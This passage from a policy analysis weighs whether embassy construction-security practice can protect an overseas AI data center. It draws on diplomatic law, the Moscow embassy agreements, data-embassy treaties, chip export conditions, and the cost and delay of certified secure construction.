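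The convention only partly covers building materials. The host must let in goods for official use duty-free, but it does not agree to leave them unopened. If steel arrives as ordinary freight instead of in a diplomatic bag, customs officers can presumably inspect it.

A government also needs the host country's agreement to add 500 builders to its embassy staff. It may choose its own staff, but the host may limit the embassy's size to what it considers reasonable and may reject any individual without giving a reason.

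The United States and China agreed that each could use its own workers to build its new embassy, and that long-term workers would count as the embassy's administrative and technical staff, as Dawn reported. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host may not arrest or prosecute these staff, although others can sue them over what they do outside their duties. Chinese police therefore could not lawfully have detained a long-term American electrician and offered to release him in return for a favor.

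### The Moscow agreements of 1972 and 1992

The Soviet Union at first wanted a Soviet contractor to carry out and control every phase of the American project, according to American Embassy Moscow. The talks made no progress until 1972, when an American team proposed dividing the work. The resulting agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, covered both the American complex in Moscow and the Soviet one in Washington.

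| | 1972 agreement | 1992 supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation and structure | Host country's workers and materials | Americans, with American materials |
| Other building systems | Host country's workers, supervised by the owner; materials of the owner's choice | Americans, with American materials |
| Interior finishing | Owner's choice of workers and materials on the top four floors | Americans, with American materials |
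| Design | American architects, with detailed structural design by the Soviet contractor | Controlled by the Americans |

In 1972, American negotiators tried to protect the embassy by reserving the finishing of the top four floors for American workers, much as today's rules reserve the closing and painting of a secure room for cleared workers. But they let the Soviets build the structure, and the KGB planted devices throughout it before the finishing could begin.

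The 1992 supplement corrected this mistake for the new construction. The talks began with the Soviet Union and ended with Russia six months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia's wish for better relations probably did more to change the terms than any legal argument. A company can't count on a similar change in its host country.

Later construction was not always limited to Americans. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that HOK, which designed Top Hat, had hired a Russian firm to help with another annex. The annex, which the State Department expected to open in 2015, would complete a building program that the two governments first agreed to in 1969.

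### One embassy for another

The 1972 agreement also required the two countries to move into their new chanceries at the same time, which gave Washington leverage when the Moscow project fell behind. According to *BUILDING THE ONE WHERE DIPLOMATS PLACE WALLS*, a press article in the CIA's online archive, the Soviets had almost finished their own chancery but could not get a certificate of occupancy until the American one was complete. The United States had already let Soviet diplomats move into their new apartments, but it could still keep them out of the chancery.

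In June 1987 the House of Representatives voted 414–0 to bar the Soviets from their new embassy until the United States was assured of adequate security in Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Hold Soviet Embassy Hostage Till U.S. Building Is Secure*.

It is hard to tell how much this leverage achieved. The threat of keeping the Soviet chancery empty did not deter the KGB from bugging the American one, and the United States did not get its new construction terms until five years after the House vote. By then the Soviet collapse had changed the relationship. Still, American negotiators were in a stronger position because they could offer something in return for better terms.

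Formally equal terms also gave unequal results. In Time's *Getting Snookered*, Lawrence Eagleburger, a former official, complained that "Every Administration since Johnson got snookered on this". The results were unequal partly because the Soviets used their rights more fully. After they protested that someone had planted a bug on their Washington site, two Soviets had to be present whenever workers poured concrete. The United States denied planting it.

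Governments still apply reciprocity to embassy property. Under *22 USC 4305*, the secretary of state may make a foreign mission give up property that exceeds the limits its government places on American missions. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs lets missions acquire property "on the basis of reciprocity". In 2017 the State Department was trying to trade new Chinese properties in Chicago, Los Angeles and San Francisco for American ones in Shanghai, Shenyang and Chengdu, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of Embassy Beijing and Constituent Posts, China* (2017).

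### Bargaining over materials in China

Leaked American cables show how much a government may have to concede to control its building materials. In late 2008 the United States wanted China to sign a second construction agreement, mainly so that the US could build a consulate in Guangzhou. China wanted help with its old chancery in Washington, which it planned to renovate.

Li Chao, a senior official at the Chinese foreign ministry, wanted the terms of a 2003 agreement on the new embassies to cover the renovation as well, including its permits, shipments and visas. He said this was as important to China as "visual control" of construction materials and equipment was to the United States, according to US Embassy Beijing's *Dcm Urges Mfa to Sign Coca Ii Agreement* (2008). The phrase presumably meant that Americans could keep their shipments in sight, as the embassy method requires.

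Delay favored China because the construction bids for Guangzhou were due to expire, and an American diplomat warned that it might jeopardize the funding. Li said he had managed budgets himself and understood what could happen to "idle" money.

The Americans could help with visas and shipments, but they said it would be difficult if not impossible to exempt the renovation from Washington's local permit rules. In February 2009 they offered instead to correct the imbalance by scaling down their own privileges for an annex at the Beijing embassy (US Embassy Beijing, *MFA AGREES TO REVIEW AND COMMENT ON COCA I SIDE LETTER*, 2009). A week later Li replied that China had overcome conflicts with its own local laws to include visual control, and suggested the United States could do the same (US Embassy Beijing, *CHARGE DELIVERS REVISED COCA II AGREEMENT TO CHINESE MFA*, 2009).

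The United States and China signed an agreement on August 20, 2009. It covered new construction, expansion, renovation and demolition at both embassies, at five consulates in each country and at China's mission to the United Nations, according to China Daily's *US, China sign agreement on diplomatic facilities* (2009).

The cables give only the American account of these meetings, and they do not describe Chinese officials opening any particular crate. But they are good evidence that diplomatic status does not automatically give a country the right to watch its own materials, since the United States had to negotiate for that right and China asked for something in return.

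### What a company has by default

A commercial data center has none of an embassy's protections unless somebody negotiates them. A local court can order a search or seize equipment over an unpaid debt, and the police can enter with whatever authority local law requires.

Customs officers can open any of the 72 containers of racks in the 100 MW example. If they open one out of the courier's sight, the embassy rules would bar its racks from the secure halls.

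The host also decides who may work there. The mixed staffing plan in the example needs 280 cleared people, and each American among them would need permission to live and work in the country. Gulf governments also press private employers to hire local citizens. Fire and labor inspectors may expect to walk through the building, and permitting officials may want detailed drawings of the rooms the company most wants to keep private.

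Utilities give the host another kind of control. Hyde reported in 1990 that, according to Soviet officials, the local network in Moscow could not support both the unfinished chancery and another large building, so the Americans might have to pay for upgrades and wait for them. A site that draws 110 to 130 MW depends much more on its power supplier's goodwill than an office building does, because an office building can run on a few generators for a while.

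Contracts can give a company some legal protection. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone has its own courts and applies English common law to commercial disputes. But the UAE's federal criminal law still applies there, so a company that chose the zone for its contracts would still be subject to the UAE's police. The company might win compensation for an unlawful search through an arbitration clause, but only after the search had taken place.

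The United States also could not simply declare the data center part of its embassy. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lists an embassy's functions, such as representing its government, negotiating and protecting its citizens. Selling access to an AI model fits these functions poorly, even though the list also includes promoting economic relations. An embassy also needs the host country's express consent to open offices in another city.

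### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Governments have borrowed from diplomatic law to protect computers. A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another under protections like those of an embassy. Estonia runs most of its public services online. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of essential records there in case an invasion or a cyberattack disabled its systems at home.

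Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg makes the space that holds the Estonian servers inviolable. Luxembourg's officials need Estonian consent to enter, and the equipment and data are immune from search, requisition and seizure. Luxembourg must also protect the premises.

The agreement extends this protection against legal demands to a room that is neither an embassy nor inside one. But Estonia did not build the high-security data center that houses its servers, which belongs to the Luxembourg state. Like a country that moves into an embassy building the host has already built, Estonia had no say over who poured the concrete or laid the original cables.

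That is reasonable for Estonia, because Luxembourg is also a member of the European Union and NATO, and Estonia is mainly worried about Russia. It would be riskier for a company that feared tampering during construction. The agreement also protects a government's data, so a company that wanted the same treatment for its model weights would need the US government to negotiate on its behalf and a host willing to give a private business privileges that states normally grant only to each other.

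Nothing prevents two governments from adding construction terms to such an agreement. They could model the terms for workers and materials on the 1992 Moscow supplement, and the terms for servers on the Luxembourg agreement.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has proposed a version of the idea that would include companies. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment in April 2025. The consultation closed in May, and the law was still a draft at the end of the year.

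The draft describes three kinds of hub. A private hub is for a foreign government's own use and comes closest to Estonia's arrangement. In an extended hub, an operator with a Saudi agreement serves customers under the law of a foreign state. In a virtual hub, a service provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state, and that state's courts can issue orders about the data.

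An American AI company might use either of the last two. The main benefit would be that American law, not Saudi law, would govern demands for the data. This matters to a bank or ministry worried that a Saudi court could order someone to hand over its files.

The Saudi draft's choice of law for data matters less to a company worried about implants. It would not, by itself, let the company bring in its own electricians, keep customs officers from opening its crates or turn away a building inspector. Nor would it stop a spy from copying the weights through a hidden connection, since the spy would not be making a legal demand. The company would have to negotiate construction terms separately, and it should not plan around a draft that the Saudi government can still change.

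### Building on an American base

A US military base abroad looks more promising, because the United States already controls who enters. A status-of-forces agreement sets out the legal position of American troops in the host country, including which country's courts can try them and how their supplies pass through customs. The Department of Defense also has rules for building SCIFs on overseas bases, so builders there could follow existing procedures.

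However, the base usually remains the host's territory, and the agreement may give the host a large part in construction. German authorities, for example, normally carry out building work for American forces in Germany, with exceptions that include projects with special security needs. Control over workers and materials on a base therefore depends on the terms the two governments have agreed. The US military has more experience negotiating those terms than a technology company does, and more to offer in return.

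The larger difficulty is that these defense agreements exist to support military forces. A data center running models for the Pentagon could fit within one, but a commercial site serving customers across the Gulf would be much harder to justify. The host country might reasonably object that an American company was using a defense agreement to avoid local laws. The US-UAE defense agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check what it would allow.

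A base is also a likely target. Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the main American air base in Qatar, in June 2025. A company that moved onto a base in response to the later attacks on AWS might gain better air defenses, but it would also be closer to what Iran most wants to hit. The base would probably need a new power plant too, since few bases have 100 MW to spare.

### Chips as leverage

The United States cannot repeat exactly what it did with the Soviet chancery, because no foreign government is waiting to occupy a matching data center in Washington. But it does control the supply of advanced American chips, which the Gulf states want.

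In September 2024 the Commerce Department created a program that lets approved overseas data centers receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. Applicants have to describe their physical security and accept on-site reviews by American officials. In November 2025 the department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

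Conditions like these can cover construction, which data embassies do not. The department could refuse to release chips until the builder had followed an approved construction security plan, used cleared workers for the sensitive jobs and shipped the racks under guard. It could also ask to inspect the building before the walls were closed. The announcement of the November approvals did not describe any such terms.

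A license condition binds the company that wants the chips, but not the host country's police or customs service. If the UAE refused visas to the cleared workers, the company would have to break the condition or stop building, so Washington would also need a commitment from the host government. The agreements announced in May 2025 are a natural place to seek one, since the Gulf projects depend on the chips.

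Withholding chips could give the United States leverage for longer than withholding the Soviet chancery did. Once a country has moved into its embassy, the host has little left to withhold. A data center continually needs replacements for chips that fail, and perhaps a complete new set every few years, so the United States could renew its demands each time.

Washington would have to be willing to stop the chips, even though doing so would hurt the American company that owned them and its American customers, and might lead the host to turn to Chinese suppliers. Chips already delivered would stay in the host country. Washington is in the strongest position before the first shipment, when the host wants the project and has received nothing.

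### The host's side

A host government has good reasons to resist these terms. It would give up the right to enter one of the country's largest industrial buildings, where the owner could run almost any software for almost anyone. If a worker died there, local police would need a foreign company's permission to investigate. Citizens might also suspect that the building was being used to spy on them.

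Governments raised similar worries about embassies when they negotiated the Vienna Convention. According to the United Nations' historical note on the treaty, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, some feared that embassies would use radio transmitters to broadcast local propaganda from inviolable buildings that the host could not control. The final text lets an embassy install a transmitter, a far less powerful machine than a large data center, only with the host's consent.

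Jobs are another concern. The example site employs 1,000 people at the peak of construction but needs only about 30 technicians for the server halls after it opens. If foreigners take the construction jobs, the host country may question what it gains in return for a heavy load on its power grid. A similar issue arose on a smaller scale in Washington when China brought in several hundred laborers to build its embassy. The South China Morning Post noted the irony that the plan went ahead just as a proposal to admit Mexican workers to the United States had failed.

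Legal privileges for Americans can also become a political issue. In 1964 Iran's parliament gave American military advisers the immunities of an embassy's administrative and technical staff, the same status that the builders in Beijing later had. The cleric Ruhollah Khomeini denounced the law as a surrender of Iran's independence, and the shah's government sent him into exile. He returned in 1979 to lead the revolution. The law was only one of many grievances, but it shows that a friendly ruler's concession can give the opposition a cause.

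The United States told China that it could not exempt a Chinese building from Washington's permit rules, so it should not be surprised if Abu Dhabi or Riyadh wants to apply its own fire code to an American data center.

A workable agreement would probably grant the site less than full inviolability. Local companies could build everything outside the secure area, work that accounts for 500 of the 1,000 jobs in the mixed staffing plan. Fire and labor inspectors could enter the secure halls by appointment with an escort, and firefighters could enter at once in an emergency.

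The convention's rule on diplomats' personal baggage is a useful model for customs inspections of server racks. Officials may inspect a bag only if they have serious grounds to suspect that it contains something forbidden, and only in front of the diplomat or a representative. Under the same rule, a customs officer with serious grounds for suspicion could open a crate of server racks, and the courier could keep it in sight throughout.

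## Approval before construction, and the cost in money and time

Even if a host country admits a company's workers and doesn't open its crates, someone has to decide before construction starts whether the security plans are good enough. For embassies, Congress has settled who decides and when. The owner of a private data center has no obvious official to ask, and would also have to pay for the extra work and wait for it. The premise about capacity depends on approval, money and time as well as legal authority.

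### The laws of 1986 and 1987

After terrorists attacked the American embassy in Beirut in 1983, the State Department began a large program to build safer embassies, according to GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2018). In August 1986, Congress passed a diplomatic security act that authorized $857.8 million for buildings abroad over two fiscal years (U.S. Code, *§ 4851. Authorization*).

Terrorism was the main reason for the program, but the act also dealt with problems that had helped the KGB. Its provisions are in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. Congress gave the secretary of state 90 days to write stricter security rules for contractors, who could see blueprints only under those rules. The State Department had to fill its professional building staff with people who had a background in construction, construction law or contract management.

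The act also favors American firms for large projects and for most projects involving technical security. To qualify, a firm must fill at least 65 percent of the supervisory jobs on the site with US citizens, down from 80 percent before December 2024. Congress relaxed several other conditions at the same time, which suggests the department was having trouble finding enough qualified bidders.

The stronger rule came in December 1987, in section 160 of Public Law 100-204. It applies to any new building or major renovation abroad that will hold classified material or classified work. Before starting, the secretary of state has to certify to the foreign affairs committees of the House and Senate that:

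- the department has taken "appropriate and adequate steps" to secure the construction project, and has evaluated how it is handling every security-related factor
- the finished building will adequately protect both its secrets and its staff
- the department has a plan for keeping the building secure afterward, including the equipment and people this will take

The secretary must first consult the head of the intelligence community, now the director of national intelligence. If the director disagrees with the certification, the director must object in writing, and the chairs of both committees can read the objection. The law also covered moving into buildings already under construction, so it applied to the unfinished Moscow chancery.

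### From a proposal to an occupied building

The State Department's *Construction Security Certification Program* (2002) turned the law into a sequence:

1. The office that wants the building gives the department's construction bureau full details of the project.
2. The construction bureau writes a construction security plan, with a statement of the work, a labor schedule and a procurement plan.
3. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security, which is separate from the construction bureau, reviews the plan and consults the intelligence agencies.
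4. The secretary of state, or the under secretary for management, certifies the project to Congress.
5. The department awards the contract, and building starts.
6. Diplomatic Security inspects the work and approves the building before anyone moves in.

Congress received certifications for all new office buildings and for renovations costing $1 million or more. Diplomatic Security approved most smaller jobs itself, including some that cost under $100,000 but needed more than 15 person-days of labor.

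Inspectors checked new office buildings at least twice. The first inspection, at the start of construction, included a search for listening devices, which gave later inspectors a baseline. The last took place while the contractor was still on site and could fix any problems the inspectors found. When possible, inspectors also came halfway through, once the building had its outside doors and windows.

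In an emergency, the rules let staff repair dangerous damage in a secure area without asking first, but they had to report immediately who had made the repairs and how they had kept the area secure. The repair still had to meet the certification standard afterward. A data center would need a similar rule, because its operators can't wait for approval from Washington when a water leak threatens the servers.

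### What section 160 would have changed in Moscow

In Moscow, the United States signed the construction contract before it dealt with the risk of listening devices. With each new warning, stopping would have meant abandoning more of the building and explaining a longer delay.

Section 160 moves the decision to a time when stopping the project would waste little more than the design work. It also makes one official accountable for the decision. In Moscow, so many offices shared responsibility that each could reasonably think another was dealing with the problem. A procurement plan would have shown, before the contract was signed, that the columns were coming from a Soviet factory.

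The law requires officials to assess security early, but they can still get it wrong, and it might still not have saved the chancery. American intelligence agencies believed in 1979 that they could find and neutralize Soviet devices, so their director might not have objected, and the secretary of state could then have certified the project in good faith. Section 160 does not require a congressional vote on a certification or give Congress a veto, and a determined secretary can certify a weak plan.

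Early approval also makes a project less flexible. According to the State Department's *Capital Construction and Major Rehabilitation Projects* (2005), the department would consider design changes after planning only if circumstances changed in a major way. Later changes are expensive because the plan has already fixed the layout and the electrical, cooling and security systems. This is workable for an embassy because the needs of a visa section change slowly, but an AI company may learn halfway through construction that its next racks need more power and larger pipes. If the company needed new approval for each such change, it would probably do better to get a range of designs approved at the start.

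### The SCIF rules in 2026

A company that followed the SCIF specifications would be using a document that is about to change. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists the current version as 1.5.1. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher 2026) describes a January 2025 order from the director of national intelligence that all SCIFs in the United States meet the current requirements by the end of 2028. Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, wrote that the order shocked the defense industry because many firms had older rooms to rebuild.

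On May 4, 2026, the center withdrew the compliance plans that went with the 2028 deadline, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). The property firm reported that version 1.5.1 remained in force, that the center had announced a revision, and that already approved rooms might also have to meet the new requirements. The firm advises clients on secure buildings and would benefit if they kept investing, but its warning is consistent with the 2025 order.

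ICS 705-01, the shorter physical security standard that the specifications supplement, is also due for revision. An industry representative told a government advisory committee in March 2026 that he expected the document "in Q1", according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). It is unclear from the minutes which year he meant.

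Rule changes during a project matter more to a data center than to a single office. A company that starts designing a data center in late 2026 might not open it until 2028 or 2029, and the rules for walls or radio shielding could change in the meantime. The company should ask whoever approves the plan to put in writing which version of the rules applies.

### Who could certify a private data center

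The secretary of state could not certify a commercial data center under section 160, because the law covers buildings for classified work and the department's procedure covers buildings under an ambassador's authority. A private company's model weights are normally unclassified, however valuable they are.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency approves private firms' classified facilities, but each firm needs a government sponsor. An AI company might get a sponsor by running a model for an agency at its overseas data center. That agency would then have a reason to inspect the halls used for its work, though perhaps not the adjacent ones. But the agency might refuse to put classified work in the Gulf at all.

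Recent federal policy on computer security has a similar gap. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established a national manager who can issue emergency directives for national security systems, which are roughly the computers that the government or its contractors use for military, intelligence and classified work. That authority probably wouldn't cover a company's own model weights unless the company ran them for an agency.

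The nearest model for a certifier is the Defense Department's program for checking contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The program has three levels. At the middle level, a contractor must meet 110 security requirements and either assesses itself or hires an accredited outside assessor, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Government assessors assess contractors at the top level.

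This shows that an official scheme can protect unclassified information and use private assessors to do much of the checking. But the assessors look mainly at computer networks and would not know whether someone had tampered with a wall. Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement for middle-level contracts in November 2026, but the Department of Defense suspended that step in July. During the suspension, it is relying on self-assessments and selected government checks, according to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*.

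Since January 2026, cleared contractors have also been able to approve their own open storage areas, where they keep classified material outside a safe, if they follow the government's procedures. This may be reasonable for an office in Ohio, where government inspectors can visit easily, but it would be a poor model for a data center abroad, because the company certifying the building would also lose money while it waited for approval.

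The Commerce Department has the most leverage because it licenses chip exports. Its conditions for overseas data centers come closest to a certification, but as far as the public terms show, it has not required anyone to certify a construction plan before construction began.

A workable certifier would probably combine Commerce's power to license chips with the intelligence agencies' knowledge of hidden devices. Commerce could refuse to license the chips until it had approved a construction security plan. The director of national intelligence could review the plan and, as in section 160, put any objection in writing. Private assessors could do the routine visits, but Commerce should choose them, because an assessor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

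This would need new staff, and the existing system is already slow. Industry representatives told the advisory committee in March that approving secure facilities was taking 12 to 18 months. They also complained that a draft government tool for assessing the risk from emanations rated almost every case as high risk. They have an interest in cheaper rules, but if they are right, the tool would do little to help decide which halls need expensive shielding.

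### What embassies have cost

Official records show clearly that secure embassies are expensive and often late, but much less clearly how much of the cost and delay is due to precautions against spying.

The Moscow complex is the best-documented case. The State Department expected it to cost $75 million to $100 million and had committed about $146 million by March 1987, before anyone had rebuilt the chancery. GAO counted 80 changes to the American firms' contracts, which together added about $10.9 million. Security changes were the most expensive kind, but even if the whole $10.9 million had gone to security, it would explain only 15 to 24 percent of the overrun:

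$10.9 million ÷ ($146 million − $75 million) ≈ 15 percent

$10.9 million ÷ ($146 million − $100 million) ≈ 24 percent

Those contracts may not include some security spending, such as the Seabees' wages. Still, much of the overrun had ordinary causes, including inflation, new requirements and a Soviet contractor that fell behind. The two governments eventually filed damage claims against each other.

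The larger security bill came afterward. The department had spent about $137 million by March 1987, and Congress later appropriated $240 million for the Top Hat reconstruction:

$137 million + $240 million = $377 million

That is roughly four to five times the original estimate. The total covers apartments and other buildings as well as the chancery, and about 64 percent of it went to replacing and finishing a building that the KGB had bugged. Moscow is therefore better evidence of the cost of skipping the embassy method than of the cost of using it.

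The 500,000-square-foot Beijing embassy reportedly cost $434 million, or about $870 per square foot. That is an average across five buildings, of which only the chancery was built using the full method. The chancery probably cost well above the average per square foot, because the department had to fly in its workers and ship its materials under guard.

The wider programs are harder to interpret. GAO's *State Department* (1991) reviewed 57 projects in the program that followed the Beirut attack. More than half were over a year late, and costs had risen by an average of 21 percent. Changes in security requirements were one cause, along with poor estimates, trouble buying land, design changes and weak contractors. By November 1990 the State Department had finished seven of the projects and suspended, deferred or canceled 28, and it eventually completed 24.

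The next program, which began after terrorists bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, went better. The department completed 77 embassies and consulates by 2017, in an average of about 36 months each, nearly three years faster than before. In 2018 the GAO credited a standard design and contracts that made one firm responsible for both design and construction. Costs rose on most projects but generally stayed within the allowances planners had made.

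GAO put the program's total cost at about $24 billion. That averages about $250 million for each of the 98 embassies, of which 77 were finished and 21 were still under construction. The total also includes the cost of annexes.

Most of these embassies were in countries where bombs were a bigger worry than listening devices. Their cost includes blast-resistant construction, quarters for Marines, and sites large enough to keep the buildings at least 100 feet from the perimeter. The totals do not show how much the department spent on cleared workers or guarded shipping, but the department was able to certify dozens of projects and still build each one in about three years.

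Fisher estimates that a space meeting the SCIF standard costs several times as much as a traditional office. GAO found in 1990 that security accounted for most of the cost of the $270 million plan to demolish and rebuild the Moscow chancery. Given this evidence, assuming that the full embassy method doubles the cost of a building seems modest.

### Doubling the cost of the shell

At The Wall Street Journal's price per gigawatt, the 100 MW data center would cost at least $5 billion. Assume that this divides as follows:

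- Computing and network hardware: $3.5 billion, or about $4.9 million for each of the 714 racks
- Power and cooling equipment: $1.2 billion
- The building shell, including its walls, floors, roof and interior: $300 million

The split is an assumption, but hardware accounts for most of the budget of any AI data center with recent chips. The table shows what happens if security makes parts of the building more expensive.

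| Change | Extra cost | Share of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Shell costs twice as much | $300 million | 6 percent |
| Shell costs three times as much | $600 million | 12 percent |
| Shell, power and cooling all cost twice as much | $1.5 billion | 30 percent |

Expense is a weak objection to using the embassy method on the server halls. Doubling the cost of construction adds 6 percent to the total cost of a data center, whereas it nearly doubles the cost of a chancery, because most of that cost is the building. The whole Beijing embassy cost less than 9 percent of what the example data center would, or about 13 percent if prices have risen by half since 2008.

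The objection is stronger if the owner also fears sabotage. Cleared workers would then have to install the transformers, pumps and chillers, and the extra cost could reach $1.5 billion. Assuming that costs double is probably too pessimistic here, since much of the $1.2 billion pays for machinery that costs the same whoever installs it. But a company would find it hard to accept even half of the extra cost if its competitors were not paying it.

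The calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the building secure. At $300,000 each, the 30 or so technicians in the server halls would cost $9 million a year, which is small compared with revenue of nearly $200 million a month. Guards, couriers and inspections would add to this, but would have to cost far more than the technicians to change the result.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center about $550 million, or 11 percent of the $5 billion in the example. (Their own figure of 5.5 percent is a share of the site's lifetime value, which is larger than its construction cost.) That comes to about $46 million a month, so doubling the cost of the shell costs as much as a short delay:

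$300 million ÷ $46 million per month ≈ 6.5 months

If the embassy method doubled the cost of the shell and delayed the opening by a year, the delay would be the larger expense. The estimate of the delay's cost is for a site in the United States, and the cost may vary from month to month, but the delay would still be the larger expense unless it cost almost 50% less than estimated.

The delay the method would cause is harder to estimate. AI companies build quickly. The developer Crusoe broke ground at OpenAI's Abilene site in June 2024, and the site was running an estimated 100,000 chips 18 months later. xAI said it built the first phase of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days, although it started with an empty factory. A company following the embassy method abroad could not take that shortcut, because it would not have monitored the factory's construction.

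If a secure data center took 36 months, like the average embassy, instead of Abilene's 18, the delay would cost about $825 million at the same monthly rate. This probably overstates the effect of security, because embassy builders also work in places with poor roads and few suppliers, and they often have to build several structures on one compound. Cushman & Wakefield says planning, building and approving a SCIF takes 12 to 24 months or longer in most cases, but its clients are fitting out rooms in the United States that are far smaller than a data center.

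The delay also depends on what else the company is waiting for. Suppose plan approval takes 12 months and the site cannot get electricity for 24. If the company starts both at once, approval adds nothing to the schedule. If it seeks approval only after the power is ready, approval adds the full 12 months and costs $550 million. Companies should therefore start looking for a certifier when they start looking for land. Starting early helps less in the Gulf, which attracts companies partly because its governments can build power plants quickly.

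Similarly, an eight-month clearance investigation costs little if the company submits workers' names eight months before it needs them on site. Late investigations are expensive if a finished shell stands empty because no one is cleared to close the walls. Extra money would not help much, since a company can't pay the government to investigate its electricians faster, and there are few cleared electricians to hire from elsewhere.

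Time is therefore a tighter limit than money for a company worried mainly about theft, but the two could be about equally serious if the company also has to secure its power and cooling equipment.

The company could save time by copying what the State Department did after 1998. It could get one standard design approved, including the shielding, cable entrances and secure storage, and then use it at several sites. Critics complained that the department's standard embassies looked like fortresses and were poorly adapted to local conditions, but people care less about how a data center looks. Certifiers would still have to check the workers, suppliers and shipping routes at each site, because those would differ.

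If the 714 racks are already in a warehouse when an inspector finds a problem, the $3.5 billion of hardware loses about $58 million in value a month, assuming a five-year life. The delay estimate may already include some of that loss. If the company waits for approval of the construction plan before it commits to a delivery date for the racks, a problem with the plan will cost it much less. But waiting may also lose the company its place in the queue for chips, so Commerce has a good reason to decide on the plan and the export license together.

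Even when the steps are well ordered, an inspector may find an unexplained cable a month before opening. The State Department had spent about $23 million on the Moscow chancery by 1986, and officials had still found it very hard to stop the project. A delay at the 100 MW site would cost $23 million in two weeks, or the inflation-adjusted equivalent in about six. The certifier therefore needs the power to keep the halls closed, and the company should not be able to replace them.
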